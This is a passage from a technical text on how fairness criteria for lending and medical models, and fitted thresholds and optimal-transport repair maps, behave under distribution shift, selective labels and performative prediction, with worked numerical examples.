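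Demographic shift does not change the rates within each group, because each group's distribution stays the same. All the fairness criteria therefore still hold, although the figures for the whole population change.

Suppose a new branch raises group B from a fifth of the lender's applicants to a third. The lender's original decisions are wrong about 20% of applicants from group A and 29% from group B, so the shift raises its overall error rate from 21.8% to 23.0% and lowers its overall PPV from 0.74 to 0.70. A manager who watches only the totals would think the model was getting worse, although it treats both groups as before. The thresholds may no longer be the most profitable fair ones, since mistakes about group B now affect profit more.

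The protection applies only to the groups that the analyst defined. If half of group B's repayers live in the city and half in the country, and the thresholds approve 90% of the city repayers and 80% of the country repayers, group B's TPR is 85%. If the new branch is rural and three quarters of group B's repayers now come from the country, the TPR falls to 82.5%. This is a pure demographic shift for the four groups made by splitting A and B by residence, but an analyst who records only A and B will see a rate change within group B.

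### Criteria against shifts

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, list general conditions for transfer. The gap in acceptance rates carries over if the distribution of the model's input features stays the same within each group. The equalized-odds gap carries over if that distribution stays the same within each combination of group and outcome. The following table is derived from these conditions and the identities. It assumes that the rule stays fixed and meets the criterion in the source population. "Fails" means that the criterion generally fails, though the changes in two groups can cancel by chance.

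| Criterion | Covariate shift | Group-conditional prevalence shift | Demographic shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails | Fails, unless the changes in prevalence balance | Holds | Holds only if each group's mix of features stays the same |
| Equality of opportunity | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Equalized odds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Fails | Fails, unless the odds change by the same factor in both groups | Holds | Fails |

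An organisation can rely on a column only if it has reason to expect its own population to change in the way the column describes. The direction of cause and effect can suggest which shift to expect, although the evidence casts doubt on both of the following examples. A disease causes its symptoms, which suggests a prevalence shift when the disease spreads. Income and debt affect whether someone can repay a loan, which suggests a covariate shift when different people apply.

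### How plausible the assumptions are in lending

American credit records from the pandemic fit neither pure case. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration on Subprime Auto Loan and Credit Card Delinquencies* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) uses a 5% sample of people with credit histories. The share of borrowers with subprime scores, below 620, fell from about 23% to 18%. Over roughly the same years, the overdue share of subprime car-loan balances rose from 12% to 15%.

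The subprime share of car-loan balances fell from about 20% to 17% while overdue rates rose across the score range. A pure covariate shift can't explain this, because loans at a given score would have gone overdue as often as before. Neither can a pure prevalence shift, because late payers' files would have looked as they did before, so more overdue loans would have meant more low scores.

This happened because relief programmes had raised many people's scores. When Driscoll and colleagues assigned borrowers their scores from the end of 2019, the subprime overdue rate for late 2023 was 10.4% instead of 15.2%. Many lower-risk borrowers had left the subprime category, so a low score indicated a higher risk than before. The change was also temporary. *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates* (Adams, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) reports that overdue rates began to rebound in the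 second half of 2021 and that the rise in scores gradually reversed. A lender that fitted thresholds at the peak would then have faced a further shift in the opposite direction. Neither analysis divides borrowers by race or sex, so they cannot show how much any gap between those groups changed.

The mortgage crisis of 2007–2009 is even stronger evidence against the prevalence-shift assumption, which requires defaulters to look the same when there are more of them. Albanesi, De Giorgi and Nosal (2022), in *Credit growth and the financial crisis*, found that the rise in defaults was concentrated among prime borrowers. According to their earlier column for the economics site VoxEU, the share of foreclosures among people in the top three quarters of the credit-score distribution rose from 35% to 70%. Many of these borrowers were investors with more than one mortgage, who had less to lose by walking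 away than people living in their homes.

Mian and Sufi, in *Household Debt and Defaults from 2000 to 2010*, reach a different conclusion using initial credit scores. They find that the bottom 40% of borrowers still held 73% of delinquent debt in 2007 and 68% in 2008. Albanesi and colleagues object that low initial scores mostly identify young people, whose scores later rise. Lenders use the score at application, so more recent scores better reflect the data a lender's model would have received.

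A recession that arrives after applicants have filled in their forms could produce this pattern. People who could only just have managed the payments would then default, and their files are better than those of the usual defaulter. The mix of files stays the same, but the probability of default for a given file changes. This is a concept shift, so nothing guarantees that equalized odds still holds. VantageScore states in *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* that the link between its credit scores and the probability of default changes with the economy by design.

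Covariate shift is more plausible over a short period in a steady economy, or when a lender expands to a new place. Chen and colleagues compared about 1.6 million US census records across states and between 2014 and 2018, with income above $50,000 as the outcome. Between states, several features shifted far more than the outcome, while within states over time, the outcome shifted more than any feature. They treat the change over time as an approximate prevalence shift, but it may be partly concept shift, because when wages rise and the cut-off stays at $50,000, people with the same job and hours move above it.

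### How plausible they are in medicine

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain why sensitivity (TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR) often change with prevalence, although medical textbooks traditionally treat them as fixed properties of a test. If they were fixed, a change in prevalence would leave equalized odds intact. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes, and a test makes most of its mistakes on people near the cut-off. When diabetes becomes more common because everyone's glucose has gone up, the shares of borderline cases among the sick and among the healthy both change, and so do the error rates.

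In their simulation of such a disease, sensitivity rose and specificity fell as prevalence increased, with changes of up to 30%. A review they cite, covering 23 sets of pooled studies, found a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about one set in three. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each extra point of prevalence. At the upper end, a ten-point rise in prevalence in one group would add five points to that group's FPR, which is enough to matter for equalized odds.

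The choice of patients can have an even larger effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection whose sensitivity and specificity are both 97% when researchers compare infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The figures are 72% and 92% in the general population. If 10% of a family doctor's patients have an infection, a patient who tests positive has a 78% chance of infection by the first figures and a 50% chance by the second. Adjusting for prevalence alone, as the identities allow, would not account for this difference.

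The prevalence-shift assumption is therefore most plausible in medicine when people either have a disease or do not, and when the severity of cases and the way doctors find them stay the same. It is less plausible when a screening programme adopts a hospital's system, because screening finds milder cases.

Schrouff and colleagues tested the assumption on photographs of skin conditions. They trained a model on patients of a US remote dermatology service and applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older. After adjustment for age and sex, three of 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency. The images also differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex, which would not happen under a pure prevalence shift. For example, older women with one type of benign growth had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States, though that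 comparison included only 18 Colombian cases. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was just over one percentage point in the US data and almost 13 points in the Colombian data.

Applying a model to different wards of the same hospital caused similar problems. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on patients in general intensive care units in Boston to predict stays of more than three days, then applied it to patients in the hospital's cardiac units. The two groups differed in age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments. After adjusting for these, the researchers found no significant further difference in test results or length of stay, although this kind of statistical test can miss a real difference when few patients are comparable. They attribute the combined shift to the reason for admission, which affects nearly everything else about a patient and was not an input to the model.

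## What happens to thresholds and repair maps fitted to earlier data?

Once the lender has fitted a correction, its software stores a few numbers, such as one threshold per group, and keeps applying them as the applicant population changes. How much harm this does depends on what each number originally measured.

Suppose a lender meets demographic parity by setting thresholds that approve the top 40% of each of two groups. If one group's scores follow a normal distribution, its threshold lies 0.253 standard deviations above the group's mean. If all the scores in that group later rise by 0.2 standard deviations, the same threshold is only 0.053 standard deviations above the new mean, and the lender approves 48% of the group. If the other group's scores have not changed, the lender still approves 40% of that group, so the approval rates now differ by eight percentage points.

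A small shift changes the acceptance rate by roughly the size of the shift times the density of scores at the threshold. The density is highest in the middle of the distribution, so the same rise causes a smaller change for a lender that approves only the top 5%, from 5% to 7.4%. But this change is larger as a ratio. Under the 80% rule, a guideline from American discrimination law that Hardt and colleagues discuss, the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher one should be at least 0.8. Rates of 40% and 48% pass with a ratio of 0.84, while 5% and 7.4% fail with 0.67.

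Parity can fail even if scores rise by the same number of points in both groups. If the standard deviation of group B's scores is half that of group A's, a rise of 0.2 standard deviations for group A is a rise of 0.4 for group B. If the lender approved 40% of each group before the rise, it now approves 48% of group A and 56% of group B.

For equality of opportunity, a group's threshold is a quantile of only the repayers' scores. It stays correct if only the number of repayers in the group changes, but not if changes in the repayers' credit files shift their scores. A fall of 0.2 standard deviations in those scores lowers a true positive rate of 80% to 74%.

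### Mixing probabilities

The randomized rule for equalized odds stores more numbers. For a lender that starts from yes/no decisions, it consists of four approval probabilities, one for each combination of original decision and group. In the earlier example, the rule approved group A applicants with probability 1 after an original yes and 11/61 after an original no. For group B, these probabilities were 60/61 and 0. The lender calculated all four from each group's old TPR and FPR.

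If p₁ is the probability of approval after an original yes and p₀ the probability after an original no, the rule turns an original rate r into

p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × r

This holds for both TPR and FPR. When r later changes, the corrected rate therefore changes by p₁ − p₀ times that amount, which is 82% of the change in group A and 98% in group B. If the original TPR fell by ten points in both groups, the corrected TPRs would fall by 8.2 and 9.8 points, and the groups would be 1.6 points apart.

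The error is larger when the original disparity disappears. Suppose group A's applicants change until its uncorrected rates match group B's, with an FPR of 0.35 and a TPR of 0.85. The lender no longer needs a correction. If it keeps the old one, group A gets an FPR of 0.467 and a TPR of 0.877, while group B gets 0.344 and 0.836. Group A's FPR is then 12 points above group B's, whereas before the shift, without any correction, it was 15 points below.

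Under a group-conditional prevalence shift, the old probabilities still achieve equalized odds, but they may no longer be a good choice. Hardt and colleagues choose the fair rule with the lowest expected loss, which depends on the share of applicants who repay. If the groups are equally large and 40% of applicants repay overall, the lender's randomized rule misclassifies about 27% of applicants. If only 25% repay, it misclassifies about 30%. Refusing everyone would then misclassify only the 25% who would repay, and it also satisfies equalized odds.

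A lender that works from scores stores two thresholds and a probability for each group that needs randomizing. Both thresholds become outdated in the way described above. The share of people who fall between them, and whose loans therefore depend on chance, also changes.

### Calibrated equalized odds

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) presents a correction for scores that must stay calibrated, meaning that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay, and likewise for every other score. When repayment rates differ between groups, only a perfect model can be calibrated in each group and also satisfy equalized odds. The method therefore equalizes a single measure of error across groups, such as the average gap between repayers' scores and 1, which is a version of the false negative rate for scores.

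The method raises the cost in the group with the lower one by withholding information. With probability α, it replaces a person's score with the prevalence of that person's group. If c_high and c_low are the two groups' costs, and c_flat is the cost of giving everybody in the low-cost group that group's prevalence as a score, then

α = (c_high − c_low) / (c_flat − c_low)

Suppose the cost is 0.40 in group B and 0.30 in group A, where half of the applicants repay. Giving everyone in group A a score of 0.5 would raise its cost to 0.50, an increase of 0.20. Matching group B requires an increase of 0.10, so α = 0.10/0.20 = 0.5, and half of group A, chosen at random, now has a score of exactly 0.5.

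Both stored numbers, the prevalence and α, come from a holdout set. If group A's prevalence falls to 0.40, the costs remain equal because they depend only on the scores of repayers, whose distribution has not changed. But calibration fails, since people with a score of 0.5 now repay 40% of the time. If the lender updates the stored prevalence to 0.40 without changing α, group A's cost rises to 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45, and the costs are no longer equal. With an approval threshold of 0.45, the same update would also change half of group A from approvals to refusals.

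A new prevalence can make the correction impossible. If group A's prevalence rises to 0.65, a flat score has a cost of only 0.35, so withholding every score would not raise the group's cost to 0.40. This limit can also arise without a shift. On COMPAS data, Pleiss and colleagues could not match the groups' false positive costs while keeping the scores calibrated.

### Repair by optimal transport

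A repair map is a rule, fitted on labelled data, that moves each group's features or scores towards a common distribution. When it changes features before a model uses them, it is called data repair, a form of pre-processing. This section includes repair maps because, like thresholds, they apply what was learned from an earlier population to new people.

Many repair maps use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. If movement is measured by squared distance, the square root of the smallest possible average movement is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions. The Wasserstein barycentre of two groups is the distribution that minimizes the weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to both groups' distributions, and is a kind of average of the two.

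Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024), in *Optimal Transport for Fairness*, consider an organisation with a large archive and few records of group membership. An employer, for example, may know every applicant's career history and education, but have survey answers about religion and gender from only a small number of them. These labelled records are the research set. The researchers aim to give a feature the same distribution in both protected groups among people with the same education. Any decision that uses only the repaired features is then independent of group at each level of education. Differences in education between the groups remain, because the researchers treat them as a social problem that the repair should not hide.

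An earlier method, from *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory* (2018), calculates a destination for each point in the sample and so has none for a point that arrives later. Langbridge and colleagues solve this by interpolation. For each feature and education level, their procedure is:

1. Place evenly spaced grid points across the range of the research data.
2. Estimate each group's distribution on the grid by smoothing its research records.
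3. Calculate the half-way distribution, the barycentre that gives both groups equal weight, so that both bear the same cost.
4. Calculate each group's transport plan, a table that gives, for every grid point, the probabilities of moving to each other grid point.

An archive value usually falls between two grid points. The procedure picks one at random, with the nearer one more likely, then draws the repaired value from that point's row in the plan. This takes little computing, however large the archive is.

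To test the procedure, they measured the difference between groups with E, a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is zero when the groups' distributions are identical. In 200 simulations, they fitted the repair on 500 research points and applied it to 5,000 archive points. They then tested it on the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, using 10,000 research records and 35,222 archive records.

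| Data and feature | Research, before | Research, after | Archive, before | Archive, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, feature 1 | 7.486 | 0.090 | 6.279 | 0.393 |
| Simulated, feature 2 | 7.271 | 0.093 | 6.377 | 0.444 |
| Adult, age | 1.108 | 0.339 | 0.546 | 0.310 |
| Adult, weekly hours | 2.700 | 0.532 | 1.311 | 0.367 |

In the simulations, E fell by about 93% in the archive. In the Adult dataset, it fell by 72% for weekly hours but only 43% for age. The absolute values deserve little weight. The simulated groups are normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart, so the formula gives an E of exactly 0.5, but the estimates before repair were more than ten times that. The figures are more useful for comparing data before and after repair.

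The repair depends on two conditions. Research and archive records must be independent draws from the same distribution, which must not change over time. Each archive record must also have a group label, or a good estimate of one, because the two groups have different repair plans. Langbridge and colleagues warn that drift in the archive would weaken the repair, and they see signs of it in Adult, where E before repair is less than half as large in the archive as in the research set. This evidence is only suggestive, because E was also 12% to 16% lower in their simulated archive than in the simulated research set, although both came from the same distribution by design. Some of the difference in Adult may therefore come from how they estimated E.

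### The same idea applied to scores

Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, move scores to a barycentre instead of features, which makes their method post-processing. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) summarizes the approach in three steps: learn each group's distribution of scores, find the common distribution closest to them, and move each group to it. For a person from group s, the formula is

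new score = p_A × Q_A(u) + p_B × Q_B(u), with u = F_s(old score)

Here F_s(old score) is the share of group s at or below that score, Q_A(u) and Q_B(u) are the scores at rank u in groups A and B, and p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population. Someone who scores higher than 70% of their own group receives a weighted average of the two groups' 70th-percentile scores. Both groups end up with the same score distribution, so demographic parity holds at any threshold the lender later chooses.

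To apply the formula, the lender stores a sorted list of old scores from each group and the two population shares. Chzhen and colleagues prove that, for any model and any distribution, the expected gap in acceptance rates at the threshold where it is largest is at most 6/√(n + 1), where n is the number of stored cases in the smaller group. With 10,000 cases, the bound is six percentage points. The proof assumes that new people come from the same distribution as the stored lists.

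Outdated population shares do not affect parity. If group B grows from a fifth of applicants to a third, the old formula still moves both groups to one common distribution, though a different one would now change scores less. An outdated list of a group's scores does affect parity, because the map in effect stores a threshold for every possible acceptance rate. If the group's normally distributed scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations, its median member outranks 58% of the old list, and a cut-off meant to approve the top 40% approves 48% of the group, exactly as the single threshold did.

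Later versions of data repair have improved on other weaknesses but kept the stationarity condition. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware data Repair using Optimal Transport* (2024), Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten report that the original repair works poorly for groups with few research records. They add a rule to keep collecting records from each subgroup until another record barely changes the subgroup's estimated distribution. This ensures that they know the old distribution well, even for small groups, but they still assume that each subgroup's distribution does not change.

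De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data*, extend the 2018 method to new points with a smooth map that, for a single feature, keeps people in the same order. The map removes the need to solve the whole transport problem again whenever data arrive. They recommend it for use after deployment "assuming that distribution shift does not exist". Solving the problem again on all the records would not fully correct for drift either, because the new map would fit a mix of the old and new populations.

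### A worked case

N(m, 1) denotes a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. Suppose a feature follows N(0, 1) in group B and N(2, 1) in group A when the lender fits its repair. The halfway distribution is N(1, 1), and adding 1 to every value in group B and subtracting 1 from every value in group A reaches it with the least change to the values.

Wrong group labels leave a gap between the repaired means even if neither group changes. If a share ε of each group receives the other group's adjustment, the repaired means are 1 − 2ε in group B and 1 + 2ε in group A, a gap of 4ε. With 10% of labels wrong, the gap is 0.4. If the lender has to guess each person's group from this feature alone, and the groups are equally large, the best guess is wrong for 16% of people and the gap is 0.63. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) proposes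 repairs that don't need each person's protected attribute, though they handle only one attribute with two groups.

Now suppose all labels are correct but the groups drift after the lender fits the repair. In the table, the gap is group A's mean minus group B's.

| What happens | Raw means (B, A) | Raw gap | Means after old repair (B, A) | Gap after old repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drift | 0, 2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 0 |
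| B rises by 0.5 | 0.5, 2 | 1.5 | 1.5, 1 | −0.5 |
| Both rise by 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5 | 2 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0 |
| B rises by 1 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2, 1 | −1 |
| B rises by 2 | 2, 2 | 0 | 3, 1 | −2 |

The old repair always subtracts 2 from the gap, even if the gap has changed. If both groups drift equally, the repair still removes the whole gap. If group B alone rises by 0.5, the repair leaves a gap of 0.5 in group B's favour. If group B alone rises by 2, the groups are identical before the repair, which then creates a gap as large as the original in group B's favour.

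Suppose the lender approves everyone whose repaired value is above 1. Without drift, it approves half of each group. After group B rises by 0.5, it approves 69% of group B and 50% of group A. After a rise of 2, it approves 98% of group B and 50% of group A. Without the repair, any single cut-off would then have approved the same share of each group. Biases have also reversed in practice, for example in Amsterdam's pilot of a model for checking welfare applications.

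The old repair is better than no repair if the raw gap is above 1, half its original size, and worse if the gap is below 1. A lender that expects the gap to shrink by an unknown amount could therefore move each group only halfway, adding 0.5 to group B and subtracting 0.5 from group A. This leaves a gap of 1 if nothing changes and a gap of −1 if the raw gap closes completely. Over that range, the largest gap in either direction is 1, compared with 2 for either the full repair or no repair. The drawback is that the lender knowingly leaves half of the present gap in place.

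Real drift rarely shifts every value by the same amount, and groups with equal means can still differ in the tails. If group B's mean stays at 0 but its standard deviation doubles, the old repair still gives both groups a mean of 1. A lender that approves only values above 3 would then approve 16% of group B and 2% of group A.

Stored data also contain few examples of the values that people drift towards. In Langbridge and colleagues' procedure, the grid covers the combined range of both groups, so group B's plan has a row for a value of 4. But almost nobody in group B had that value when the lender fitted the plan, so where the plan moves it depends mainly on how the procedure smoothed the data.

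Repair maps can become outdated even under the prevalence shift that leaves equalized odds intact. Suppose repayers in group B have an average score of 0.7 and defaulters 0.4. When the share of repayers in the group rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the group's average score rises from 0.49 to 0.55, even though scores among repayers and among defaulters haven't changed. A map fitted to the whole group's old scores now places group B too high.

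## What if the decisions themselves shape the data?

Recessions, advertising campaigns and new branches change a lender's applicants, and its lending decisions shape its data too. These decisions determine whose repayment the lender observes, so its labelled data can differ from its applicants even before it first uses the correction. They also affect borrowers' finances, and therefore their scores when they next apply.

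### Outcomes only for approved applicants

So far, the example lender has known whether the people it refused would have repaid. Without that knowledge, it has 500 approved applicants in group B, of whom 255 repaid, and 500 refused applicants with no outcome. The group's TPR is 1 if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, and 255/755 = 0.34 if all of them would have. In group A, 400 borrowers repaid, so by the same calculation the TPR is between 400/900 = 0.44 and 1. The real TPR gap could be anything from 66 points in favour of group A to 56 points in favour of group B.

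Researchers call outcomes selective labels when they are observed only after a positive decision. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes error rates in this situation as partially identified, meaning the data can only narrow them to a range. A larger sample does not shrink the range, because the number of missing outcomes grows with the sample. Demographic parity does not have this problem because it can be measured without outcomes.

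A lender that wants a single figure will probably calculate TPR from its loans alone. Using held-out loans doesn't remove the selection bias, because they passed the same selection. If the rule being tested also selected the loans, it approved everyone in the sample, so TPR is 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the equal-opportunity gap among accepted people is always zero, whatever the gap among all applicants.

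### Why the old disadvantage can survive a correction

Kallus and Zhou study a less obvious case, in which an earlier policy selected the labelled cases but the new model will decide about everybody. For example, loan officers' past approvals determine which applicants appear in the labelled data. Police learn who carries a weapon only from the people they search, and courts learn who fails to appear only from the defendants they release. Amsterdam's welfare model likewise learned from past investigations. Kallus and Zhou's model of censoring marks whether each person is in the labelled data and whether they belong to the target population. The correction equalizes rates among the people in the labelled data, but the decisions affect everyone in the target population.

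Suppose creditworthy applicants in both groups have scores spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.9. Loan officers used to approve group A above 0.5 and group B above 0.6. The lender now aims for a TPR of 0.80 by setting each group's threshold at the 20th percentile of scores among that group's repaid loans.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of all creditworthy applicants | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
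| Scores of repaid loans | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Fitted threshold | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| TPR among repaid loans | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| TPR among all creditworthy applicants | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The two groups are identical, and a single threshold of 0.5 would have given both a TPR of 0.80. The correction instead reproduces the loan officers' double standard, and a test on held-out loans would show a gap of zero.

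Kallus and Zhou prove that the remaining gap is the difference between the groups' changes in TPR:

gap in the target = (change in group A) − (change in group B)

where each change is the group's TPR in the target minus its TPR in the labelled data. Here the changes are −0.16 and −0.32, so the gap is 0.16 in group A's favour.

The sign of the gap depends on how the earlier policy distorted each group's scores. Suppose that, for group A's creditworthy members, the target scores stochastically dominate the labelled scores, meaning that at every threshold at least as large a share of the target scores lies above it. Suppose also that the reverse holds for group B's creditworthy members. The old policy then gave group A more benefit of the doubt. Kallus and Zhou prove that no equal-opportunity correction fitted to such data can favour group B, and that at least one puts it at a disadvantage.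 If the labelled and target distributions differ at every score between 0 and 1, every correction puts group B at a disadvantage, except approving or refusing everybody.

This condition is too strong for most lending, as Kallus and Zhou acknowledge. A lender that tries to avoid defaults picks high scorers from both groups, as the loan officers did in the example. Kallus and Zhou therefore give a weaker condition. If group A's change in TPR is greater than group B's for every pair of thresholds within some range, then any correction with both thresholds in that range disadvantages group B.

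They illustrate this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half from each group. The disadvantaged group has fewer bank accounts and more missed payments on average. Any correction that equalized TPR among past loans at a level between 0.58 and 0.95 left the disadvantaged group with a lower TPR among all applicants. The old policy approved people with a probability equal to their chance of repaying, which screened out more of the creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group because its scores were lower. This result therefore doesn't require prejudiced loan officers.

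Selection does no harm if it depends on group membership alone. If the officers had refused a random half of group B, the remaining repayers would still represent the group's repayers, and the fitted threshold would be right. In other cases, the direction of the gap can be hard to guess. Kallus and Zhou took data on credit-card holders and removed the 10% with the lowest incomes. Over a range of thresholds, a correction fitted to the rest would disadvantage people below the median age of about 32. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the correction would disadvantage the older group, because older people earned more but also had larger households.

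### Reweighting the labelled cases

Kallus and Zhou propose to count each labelled case more or less heavily, so that the labelled data resemble the target. This changes the data used to fit the thresholds, whereas the thresholds themselves remain post-processing. The weight is

w = P(in the target, given features and group) / P(labelled, given features and group)

A group's TPR in the target is then the total weight of its approved repayers divided by the total weight of all its repayers. If the lender keeps refused applications on file, it can estimate how likely each kind of applicant was to get a loan and use the reciprocal of that probability as the weight.

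Suppose instead that the officers approved everybody in group B above 0.6 and a random quarter of those below. Of 1,000 creditworthy applicants, 600 score above 0.6 and 400 below, so the lender has 600 high-scoring repaid loans and 100 low-scoring ones. Without weights, the 20th percentile of these 700 loans is a score of 0.62, which gives a real TPR of 0.56. With weights, each low-scoring loan counts as four, so the 20th percentile moves to 0.5 and the real TPR is 0.80 as intended. But the threshold now depends on only 100 low-scoring loans, so it has more sampling error.

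The method has three requirements:

1. The lender needs feature data from the target population, such as the refused applications.
2. Selection must not depend on the outcome once features and group are known. This fails if officers acted on impressions they never recorded, or if good borrowers took better offers elsewhere.
3. The labelled data must overlap with the target, so that every kind of applicant in the target had some chance of a loan.

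In the first version of the example, the lender gave no loans to people in group B with scores below 0.6, and no weight can make up for their absence from the data. A strict threshold always destroys overlap like this. Inconsistent loan officers help a statistician by creating overlap, which a lender loses in its later data if it replaces them with a fixed rule. The randomized rule for equalized odds keeps some overlap in group A, where it approves 18% of the applicants the original decision refused, but none in group B, where it approves no such applicants.

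### The stop-and-frisk study

Kallus and Zhou used reweighting to study New York's stop-and-frisk programme. Police stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict when a search would find no weapon. Its inputs included the precinct, the person's sex and 30 possible reasons for suspicion. They then fitted a threshold for each race to decide whom officers should search, and estimated what would happen if the police applied the rule to the whole city. To make the estimate, they weighted the stops to match the racial make-up of each precinct's residents in a 2010 census survey, capping each weight at 10.

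The positive outcome is innocence and the positive decision is not to search the person, so one minus the TPR is the share of innocent people the police would search.

| Innocent people searched | Equal opportunity, stops | Equal opportunity, city | Equalized odds, stops | Equalized odds, city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
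| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Both corrections equalized the rates among the people stopped, but citywide they would have put a heavier burden on every other group than on white New Yorkers. The citywide figures are estimates. Officers record reasons for suspicion only when they stop someone, so Kallus and Zhou had to assume that, within each precinct and racial group, residents in general would show those reasons as often as the people stopped. That assumption is hard to believe, so the study is better evidence that the mix of precincts matters than it is for the exact rates.

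### Lending to uncertain applicants to learn the outcome

A lender without overlap can create it by sometimes approving people it would normally refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues built this into a method that uses reinforcement learning, not post-processing, to learn a decision policy by trial and error. It predicts the missing outcomes and rewards policies that keep accepted and rejected applicants similar enough for those predictions to be reliable.

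In their simulated loan market, three fairness methods that measured the TPR gap only on accepted loans left real gaps of 0.30 to 0.41. A method that ignored fairness left a gap of 0.38, so the three did little to reduce it. The new method reduced the gap to 0.03, but it gained only 246 units on a starting capital of 1,000, compared with 625 for the method that ignored fairness. Learning about refused applicants was probably not the main reason for the lower gain, because a fair lender that could see every outcome gained only 157.

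### Predictions that change the outcome

Even a perfectly representative test set may not describe what happens after deployment. Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the population or the outcome. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022), in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, point out that many institutions build models for this purpose. A hospital predicts readmissions to prevent them, and if it succeeds, it changes the outcomes from which it calculates TPR and FPR.

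Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 200 in each group would be readmitted within a month without help. In each group, a model flags 160 of these 200 patients and 160 of the other 800, so equalized odds holds, with a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.20. The hospital then starts calling flagged patients. The calls prevent half of the readmissions among flagged patients in group A but only a quarter in group B, where fewer patients can get to a follow-up appointment.

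| | Either group, before | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| Readmissions | 200 | 120 | 160 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| PPV | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

The model flags the same patients as before, yet equalized odds and predictive parity both fail. The direction of the gap is also misleading, because group A benefited more from the calls, but an auditor would find that the model misses a larger share of group A's readmissions. If the calls had prevented every readmission among flagged patients in group A, the group's TPR would be zero.

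Mishler and Dalmasso describe this as a concept shift. If a share t of patients with given characteristics gets the intervention, the chance of the outcome among them is

(1 − t) × (chance without intervention) + t × (chance with intervention)

A new model changes t, so the relation between features and outcome changes even if the patients are the same. Demographic parity still holds, as it does under any concept shift that leaves the mix of features unchanged. Error rates and predictive values generally change, and they can change more when the model has more effect on decisions.

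A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. Mishler and Dalmasso simulated loan applicants and predicted who would become a homeowner. In the simulation, getting a loan multiplied the odds of ownership by ten. One of their predictors used only a random number, which satisfies equalized odds because it carries no information. They then let lenders approve more of one group's applicants with positive predictions. With their parameters, approving all of them would cut that group's false positive rate from 0.31 to 0.14, while the other group's would stay at 0.31.

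Their solution is to define fairness by counterfactual outcomes, such as whether a patient would return if nobody called. In the hospital example, the model still flags 160 of the 200 such patients in each group. This protects the criterion only against changes in the decisions. Mishler and Dalmasso assume that the patients and their responses to treatment stay the same, and a covariate shift would also change counterfactual error rates. These rates are also hard to measure, because the hospital cannot see what would have happened to the patients it called if it had not called them. It would have to leave some flagged patients without a call, or assume that its records explain who got one. The lender has had this problem from the start, because "would repay if given a loan" is a counterfactual outcome for everyone it refuses.

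### Loans that change the borrower

Lending also changes the features of future applicants. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask whether fairness criteria help a disadvantaged group once its members' credit scores have responded. In their simulation a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150, and a refusal has no effect. A loan to someone who repays with probability ρ therefore changes their expected score by

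75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive if ρ is above 2/3. The bank has a different break-even point. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable above ρ = 0.80. If it costs ten times as much, the point is 0.91.

| Chance of repaying | Expected change in score | Bank's profit, default costs 4 | Bank's profit, default costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | +64 | +0.75 | +0.45 |
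| 0.85 | +41 | +0.25 | −0.65 |
| 0.75 | +19 | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| 0.60 | −15 | −1.00 | −3.40 |

Lending slightly more than would maximize the bank's profit helps borrowers on average, until the next borrower's probability of repayment, ρ, falls to 2/3. Beyond that point, each extra loan lowers the group's average score, and enough of them leave the group worse off than if nobody had received a loan, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. A bank that maximizes profit never causes active harm if it breaks even at a ρ above 2/3.

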